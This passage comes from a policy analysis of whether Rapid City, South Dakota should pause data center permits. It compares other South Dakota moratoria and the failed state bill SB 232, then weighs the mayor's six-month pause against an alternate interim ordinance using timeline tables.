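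A company could still sue over a one-year moratorium. Eagan, Minnesota, adopted a one-year pause in February, and a data center company sued, calling it "ill-advised" and "unlawful". CBS News' *Elk River City Council rejects ordinance amendment* reported that Eagan intends to defend the pause and that another Minnesota city, Inver Grove Heights, faces a similar threat. Minnesota's law differs from South Dakota's, so the Eagan case wouldn't decide one in Rapid City.

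### What happened elsewhere in South Dakota

Counties have almost the same power as cities. The South Dakota Legislature's *Temporary zoning controls* (section 11-2-10) sets the same study condition, notice period and time limits.

| Place | Date | Length | Vote | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aberdeen | July 2026; extended 19 October | About four months, then to July 2027 | Passed both times | Rules still unfinished; a council member proposed a ban on 16 November |
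| Yankton County | 21 July 2026 | Six months, cut from twelve | Unanimous | Draft rules due back in January 2027; extension likely |
| Lincoln County | 24 February 2026; second attempt later in the year | One year proposed in February | First motion had no second; commissioners rejected the later one | Planning review, then a public meeting set for 27 October |
| Pennington County | Proposed in 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Outcome unclear |

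Aberdeen, in the northeast of the state, is the closest comparison because it is a city under the same statute as Rapid City. Its first pause ran to 18 November 2026, according to Hub City Radio's *Aberdeen City Attorney went over timeline for data center ordinance* (2026). On 6 October, Dakota Broadcasting's *Aberdeen City Council to hold public hearing regarding extending moratorium* (2026) announced that the council would hold a hearing 13 days later on extending the pause.

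Aberdeen's city council invited anyone an extension would hurt to speak at the hearing, and nobody did. It then extended the moratorium to July 2027 and added cryptocurrency mining, Dakota Broadcasting reported in *Aberdeen City Council extends moratorium* (2026). The addition closed a possible loophole, because a cryptocurrency mine is also a building full of computers that uses a lot of power. Rapid City's broad definition of a data center probably covers these mines already, but a moratorium there could name cryptocurrency mining explicitly.

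Ron Wager, Aberdeen's city attorney, said the city needed the extension to allow more time to study data centers and to relieve a housing shortage. Temporary workers building a data center in Ellendale, North Dakota, were living in Aberdeen. Shelton's list of concerns didn't include housing, but Rapid City could face the same problem if a large project brought in construction workers from elsewhere. A housing shortage is a better argument for controlling when a project starts than for refusing it.

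In November, council member Rob Ronayne proposed banning data centers within Aberdeen's city limits and said the council could vote in the coming weeks. The pause was still in force and the council was working on its ordinances, according to Dakota Broadcasting's *Councilman Rob Ronayne offers ban on data centers within Aberdeen city limits* (2026). If the council adopts the ban, Aberdeen's pause will have led to a much simpler rule than the council set out to write.

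Yankton County, in the southeast, took five weeks to adopt a moratorium. Bormann (2026) reported in *Yankton County Considering Temporary Moratorium on New Data Centers* that a roomful of residents discussed the idea with the commissioners on 16 June. The commissioners postponed a decision on 7 July and adopted the moratorium two weeks later. They had considered twelve months but settled on six after nearly an hour of public comment, with an option to add six more, according to KSCJ's *Yankton Latest County to Enact Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

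The commissioners also ordered their planning commission to start on an ordinance at once, but six months seems to have been too short. In *Yankton County Continues Work on Data Center Ordinance*, Bormann (2026) reported that the planners would work through the draft again on 9 December. The draft should return to the commissioners in January, around when the pause ends, and would then need two readings before a vote, so the commissioners will probably have to use the extension.

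Neither pause had produced permanent rules by mid-November. Montrose County had none either. It adopted a six-month pause in July and was still amending its draft after an October hearing. It had received no data center applications in the meantime, which could mean that the pause worked or that nobody wanted to build there.

These delays suggest that four to six months is optimistic for a place that starts from nothing, because limits on noise, water and power take a long time to write. Rapid City already has a draft, which should make it faster, although it has postponed that draft more than once. The delays don't show that pauses fail, since without a pause the old rules would have applied throughout.

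### Why Lincoln County said no

Lincoln County, just south of Sioux Falls, considered a one-year pause on "AI hyperscale" data centers on 24 February. Commissioner Joel Arends, who proposed it, wanted rules in place before a project arrived. About 45 minutes of testimony mostly favored the pause, but no other commissioner seconded the motion, so it never came to a vote. The commissioners then voted 3–2 to have planning staff review the existing rules.

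Tiffani Landeen, who chairs the Lincoln County commission, drafted a moratorium resolution but then decided against it. According to Tea Weekly's *Proposed AI Data Center Moratorium fails at Lincoln County meeting*, she did so because the county already confined data centers to a special planned development district, so no project could go ahead without a full rezoning, a public process and a detailed review. Sioux Falls Simplified reported that Landeen wanted to "guide growth, not halt it" and saw no emergency or lack of regulation that would justify a pause.

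That argument was a good one in Lincoln County, but it doesn't apply in Rapid City, where a data center on industrial land needs neither a rezoning nor a hearing. In Elk River, Minnesota, the council blocked a 60,000-square-foot data center by refusing to add data centers to the uses allowed in its light industrial zone. Rapid City's council gave up that power when it added them in 2024, so a pause is more useful there than in a city that can still refuse a project.

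Other objections from that meeting would apply in Rapid City. Scott Sandal, who had toured two data centers, asked what an AI data center was and whether the pause would stop all data centers or only those for AI. A pause on only "hyperscale" projects above 50 MW would let the 49.9 MW project through, so Rapid City's pause would have to cover smaller facilities to do what Shelton wants. The deputy state's attorney also said the county probably didn't have the staff to do the study itself, whereas Rapid City's planners are already doing theirs.

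Arends tried again later in the year, at a joint meeting with the Sioux Falls City Council. The commissioners rejected an amendment that would have started work on a pause in the area that the city and county regulate together, but both bodies agreed to hold a public meeting on hyperscale data centers on 27 October, Sioux Falls Simplified reported. The February debate had been hostile, and Epp (2026), in *Lincoln County Commission rejects data center moratorium*, described a speaker who promised political retaliation against commissioners who supported data centers. The audience was loud and nearly united, yet no one seconded Arends's motion, so the comments at Rapid City's open house may not move its council much either.

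A county pause applies only to unincorporated land outside city limits, as Arends explained in Lincoln County, and a city pause applies only inside them. If Rapid City alone paused data centers, a developer could look for a site just outside the city, where the rules of the surrounding Pennington County apply. Finding power, water and road access there may be difficult, but coordinated city and county pauses would prevent this.

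### The failed state bill

State Senator Taffy Howard, a Republican from Rapid City, introduced *Senate Bill 232* (2026) in the South Dakota Legislature on 4 February. It would have stopped construction or expansion of hyperscale data centers across the state through 30 June 2027. The bill defined these as data centers with a peak demand of 50 MW or more, and it also covered smaller ones that would reach that size by expanding.

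Howard wanted to give cities, counties and utilities time to deal with zoning and infrastructure. According to SDPB (2026), the state's public broadcaster, supporters argued that the industry was changing so quickly that the state should set some general rules. Opponents included electric utilities, economic development groups and representatives of proposed hyperscale projects in Sioux Falls and Deuel County. Many of them said local governments should decide.

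The Senate State Affairs Committee took up the bill on 18 February. It first adopted the South Dakota Legislature's *Amendment 232A* (2026), which replaced the single 50 MW test. A data center would count as hyperscale if it met at least two of four criteria:

- more than 250,000 square feet of space
- a peak demand of 50 MW or more
- use for training AI models or for large-scale machine learning
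- a co-location arrangement, in which customers share a building, with undisclosed users

The amendment would have made it harder to avoid the pause by staying just under 50 MW. The original bill would have exempted a 49.9 MW facility, but the amended one would have covered it if it trained AI models for undisclosed tenants. The amended bill would still have exempted the Leola design in McPherson County, even at 60 MW, because it covers only 16,320 square feet, unless it met the AI or co-location criterion.

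To keep developers from avoiding the moratorium by rushing to file, the amendment exempted a project only if the developer had all final government approvals, all required permits and signed utility connection agreements before 1 July 2026. An application like Microsoft's in Aurora wouldn't have been enough. Rapid City could use similar wording, though a court might still protect a developer with a vested right under the old rules.

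The committee then voted three times:

1. A motion to recommend the amended bill failed, 3–5.
2. A motion to send it to the "41st day" of the session, a customary way to kill a bill, tied 4–4.
3. After an argument about whether another vote was allowed, a motion to table the bill passed, 5–3.

FastDemocracy's *SB 232* (2026) lists the first and last votes, and KOTA Radio reported the tie. The committee had nine members, so either one member sat out all three votes or different members sat out each time. Howard was disappointed and felt the committee had sided with industry lobbyists over residents.

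On the same day, a House committee voted 10–2 to kill House Bill 1301, which would have combined a moratorium with limits on electricity costs, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 1301* (2026). By late February, eight of the ten data center bills listed in True Dakotan's *Tense Senate vote exposes fault lines surrounding data centers* had failed. These included tax breaks for the industry as well as the two moratorium bills, so lawmakers weren't simply siding with data centers.

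Opponents of Howard's bill argued mainly that local governments should decide, so its defeat doesn't weaken the case for a pause in Rapid City. But the defeat does mean the city can't wait for the state to act. Frank Kloucek, a farmer and Democratic former lawmaker, has since proposed another moratorium, arguing that South Dakotans shouldn't subsidize large data centers through their energy bills, News From The States reported. Even if lawmakers took up his proposal in 2027, a developer could apply for a permit in Rapid City first.

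## How did the city respond, and how do the options compare?

On 12 November, the day before Shelton probably held a press conference, Mayor Salamun announced two temporary measures. One would pause data center permits for six months. The other, the alternate ordinance, would add safeguards to the 2024 rules but let the city keep issuing permits. The Planning Commission rejected the pause on 25 November and backed the alternate ordinance. The council makes the final decision and had not yet voted at the end of November.

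### The mayor's two measures

Mayor Salamun was reacting to the Planning Commission's decision a week earlier to postpone Ordinance 6746 until January. "To not put anything in place means that it's wide open right now," he said, according to Steinley.

The first measure would halt the "issuance of any permits for data center operations" until the Planning Commission and the council had acted on Ordinance 6746, but for no more than six months. It could also hold up an application already filed, unless the developer had a vested right. Aurora's pause was narrower because it stopped only the review of new applications.

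If the council voted Ordinance 6746 down, the mayor's pause might end with the 2024 rules still in force, because a rejection would be an "action" on the ordinance. Shelton's version would continue until new guardrails existed or a year had passed. The mayor's version might also end on the day the council adopted the new ordinance, some days before it took effect. The council could avoid both problems by ending the pause only when new rules take effect.

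The word "any" could cause trouble for small users because the city's definition of a data center has no minimum size. Glayzer points out that a public library would count under a liberal enough definition. A hospital or bank that wanted to build a new server room might have to wait along with a 49.9 MW project. Exempting small facilities that mainly serve their own building would solve this.

KOTA Radio's *Rapid City Mayor Proposes Data Center Moratorium Amid Ongoing Public Debate* (2026) described the second measure as a set of additional safeguards in case the council did not approve a pause. The temporary safeguards would cover location, water use, power demand, sewer capacity, noise and vibration, according to KOTA Radio's *Rapid City Mayor Proposes Temporary Data Center Restrictions While Ordinance Review Continues* (2026). Ordinance 6746 covers the same six subjects, so the alternate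 ordinance looks like an early and probably simpler version of it.

### What the alternate ordinance would require of a 49.9 MW project

Neither Steinley nor KOTA Radio gives the alternate ordinance's limits, such as a maximum number of megawatts or a minimum distance from homes. The ordinance's effect on a 49.9 MW project depends on those limits and on who approves the permit.

If the city reused the limits in its autumn draft of Ordinance 6746, the project's 49.9 MW would be under the 50 MW power limit. The project would meet the water limit with closed-loop cooling but not with evaporative cooling, and it would need quiet fans to meet a strict night noise limit.

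A well-designed 49.9 MW data center could therefore probably meet rules of this kind. The city could still refuse it only if the alternate ordinance required a conditional use permit. Without that requirement, city staff would have to issue a permit once the developer met the written limits, as they do now.

The city could quickly add a hearing requirement to the alternate ordinance because the zoning code already has a procedure for conditional use permits. A noise limit would take longer because the city would have to choose the maximum noise level, where staff measure it and the hours when the limit applies.

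### The Planning Commission's decision

The Planning Commission voted against supporting the six-month pause and instead backed the alternate ordinance, which Salamun had offered as a fallback for the council. Leara reported that the ordinance "would still allow projects to move forward".

The council can still adopt the moratorium, because the commission only makes recommendations. But the commission's vote gives hesitant council members a reason to choose the milder alternate ordinance, and Shelton had already described council support for a moratorium as minimal. At a full meeting, the ordinance would presumably need the same six votes as a moratorium, so its advantage is political.

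Three weeks after postponing Ordinance 6746 to give staff more time, the commission backed interim rules on the same six subjects. The decisions are somewhat inconsistent, but the second is defensible if the interim rules only have to be better than the 2024 ordinance. The city can correct a badly chosen noise limit in March, but a data center permitted before then would probably keep the old limit.

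Mayor Salamun presented the pause and the alternate ordinance as an either-or choice, but the council could adopt both. The pause would stop permits at first, and the alternate ordinance's safeguards would apply if the pause expired or a court struck it down before Ordinance 6746 was ready. Council members who prefer the pause therefore still have a reason to vote for the alternate ordinance. Because Salamun sent both to the commission on the same day, the council can also reject the pause without delaying the alternate ordinance by weeks.

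### The case for a pause

The main argument for a pause is that a project could avoid the city's new rules by getting its permit before the city finishes them. Glayzer expected "grandfather provisions" to protect such a project.

Supporters of the alternate ordinance can say it addresses much of this problem. From January, a developer would have to meet the interim safeguards, so the city would no longer be "wide open". Shelton wasn't reassured and said that without a moratorium before the rules changed, "we're still at risk", Steinley reported.

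Shelton's worry is reasonable if the interim rules are weaker than the final ones. Suppose the alternate ordinance let staff approve a data center 500 feet from homes, and Ordinance 6746 later required 1,000 feet. A developer who got a permit and started building in February could stay at 500 feet for as long as the building stood. A pause would make that developer wait for the final rules.

A pause would also give Rapid City time to decide whether it wants data centers at all, which technical standards cannot settle. Norma Thompson told the Planning Commission on 5 November that the absence of data centers was "a selling point for the city" and that their owners live elsewhere. According to Steinley, Commissioner Eirik Heikes wanted growth to come from hospitality, health care and higher education as well as technology.

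The alternate ordinance doesn't address that question, because it is based on the assumption that data centers are acceptable if they meet certain conditions. A pause wouldn't force the council to consider the question either. Ordinance 6746 is also based on the assumption that most data centers can be acceptable, and the council could spend the whole pause on noise limits and setbacks. Residents who want a ban would still have to persuade the council to write one.

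### The case against a pause

The Planning Commission voted for safeguards that don't stop projects. In Lincoln County, Tiffani Landeen also argued for guiding growth without halting it. This approach is fairer to a developer with a good design because they can build right away. A pause delays a quiet 2 MW facility with closed-loop cooling as much as a noisy 49.9 MW one.

Sequitor Edge has the most obvious reason of any local company to make this complaint, because it announced its site well before the city introduced Ordinance 6746. A halt from January to March would do it little harm, since building is slower in winter anyway, but a halt until July would also keep it from building in the spring.

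A pause could also hurt workers. When Aurora's council voted on its pause, a speaker asked it to consider "the working families whose livelihoods depend on these opportunities", according to CBS Colorado's *Aurora passes partial data center moratorium*. In Rapid City this argument applies mainly to construction crews, since a data center has few permanent jobs. A pause would delay their work by some months, and they would lose it only if the developer gave up or built elsewhere.

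A skeptic could also say that the city doesn't need a moratorium, because it had received no permit application for a data center by mid-November. The benefit of a pause and most of its downside depend on whether someone applies before Ordinance 6746 takes effect. If nobody does, the pause will not have protected the city from anything or delayed anyone who was ready to build.

A pause would delay developers by months, while neighbors could live with a badly sited data center for decades. That favors a pause if the alternate ordinance leaves approval to staff. If the ordinance requires a hearing for large projects, the commission could refuse a bad site, and a pause would add much less.

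### Four courses compared

The table assumes that an interim measure takes effect on 1 January 2027, at the early end of the mayor's estimate. The example is a developer who applies in February to build a 49.9 MW data center on industrial land and has the necessary utility agreements.

| Course | Rules from 1 January | Result of the February application | When the course ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interim action | 2024 ordinance | Staff issue the permit if the plans meet the rules | When Ordinance 6746 takes effect |
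| Alternate ordinance | 2024 ordinance plus temporary safeguards | The project can go ahead if it meets the safeguards, with a hearing only if the ordinance requires one | Presumably when Ordinance 6746 takes effect |
| Six-month pause | No data center permits | The developer waits | When Ordinance 6746 takes effect, or on 1 July 2027 |
| One-year pause | No data center permits | The developer waits | When Ordinance 6746 takes effect, or on 1 January 2028 |

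None of the four options deals with public financing, which was a large part of Shelton's complaint. A developer could still seek TIF money during a pause. On the night of its moratorium vote, Aurora's council also discussed an ordinance to ban future sales tax incentives for data centers, CBS Colorado reported. Rapid City's council could consider a similar rule for TIF whether or not it stops permits.

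### The calendar

Salamun expected the council to hold two readings of an interim measure in December. A 10-day publishing period would follow, which could push the measure's start into January. If the second reading took place on 21 December, the 10 days would end on 31 December.

If the council adopts Ordinance 6746 by its likely deadline of 22 March, the new rules would take effect around 1 April, after 10 days for publication.

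On the mayor's schedule, an interim measure would be in force for about three months, because Ordinance 6746 would end it around 1 April. Shelton's one-year pause and Salamun's six-month pause would therefore have the same effect, and someone who trusts that schedule has no strong reason to prefer the longer one.

Glayzer expected the city to write a good ordinance eventually but had "zero faith in the speed of the deliberative process". The city's record gives that view some support. There has been more than one postponement, and the latest was for 11 weeks, from 5 November to 21 January.

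The next table shows the number of weeks between the end of each pause and the adoption of Ordinance 6746 if the city postponed the ordinance again, 11 weeks at a time, and the council didn't renew the pause.

| Further postponements | Adoption of Ordinance 6746 | Gap after a six-month pause | Gap after a one-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 March 2027 | None | None |
| One | 7 June 2027 | None | None |
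| Two | 23 August 2027 | About 8 weeks | None |
| Three | 8 November 2027 | About 19 weeks | None |
| Four | 24 January 2028 | About 30 weeks | About 3 weeks |

A six-month pause could therefore allow for one more delay like the last one, but not two. A one-year pause would start to make a difference in July 2027. The council could renew a six-month pause only by voting again, and if Shelton is right that few members support a pause now, there is a serious risk that the second vote would fail. A one-year pause would avoid that vote unless the delays continued into 2028.

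Renewal also has the advantage of making the council explain in public why the rules were late, and a short deadline may keep staff and commissioners working. Under a one-year pause, they could delay the ordinance until autumn with no immediate consequence for the city, while developers waited.

The state legislature could also cause delay. In Aberdeen, where the moratorium lasts until 1 July 2027, City Attorney Ron Wager talked about waiting to see what lawmakers do in their 2027 session, according to Hub City Radio's *Update on Data Center ordinance timeline* (2026). If Rapid City also decided to wait, a six-month pause could run out just as new state laws took effect, usually on 1 July. A one-year pause would leave another six months to adjust the city's rules.

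Rapid City doesn't have to wait for state lawmakers, though. It could adopt Ordinance 6746 in March and amend it later if state law changes. That would be safer than keeping the 2024 ordinance while lawmakers debate, especially if the council has refused a pause.

The alternate ordinance may handle long delays better than either pause. If the council wrote it to remain in force until Ordinance 6746 replaced it, there would be no gap, however late the final rules were, but it would let projects through in the meantime. If the council gave it a fixed end date, it could expire before the final rules were ready, just as a short pause could.

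### The weeks before January

None of the options covers the time before an interim measure takes effect. Even if everything went to plan, the 2024 ordinance alone would apply for the 50 days from the mayor's announcement on 12 November to 1 January. That is more than a third of the about 140 days between the announcement and the date Ordinance 6746 would take effect.

Aurora's moratorium took effect immediately, CBS Colorado reported, but Microsoft had already filed. Rapid City's two readings and publishing period give developers much more time to file.

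The main protection during those weeks is still the 2024 ordinance's requirement for proof of utility capacity. A 49.9 MW project without a power agreement would be very unlikely to get one in a few weeks, because the utility would first have to work out how to supply so large a customer.

The council could reduce the risk by applying its interim measure to every project without a permit on the day the measure takes effect. Staff need time to check the plans for a large building, so an application filed in mid-December might still be pending in January. The city could better defend the delay against a court challenge from the developer if staff had handled the application at their normal speed.

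A developer who wants TIF money for the building itself has a reason not to file for a permit just before the council votes on a pause. The council would probably have to approve the money, and rushing to file would be a poor way to win its support. A developer who could pay for the whole project privately would not have that reason to wait.
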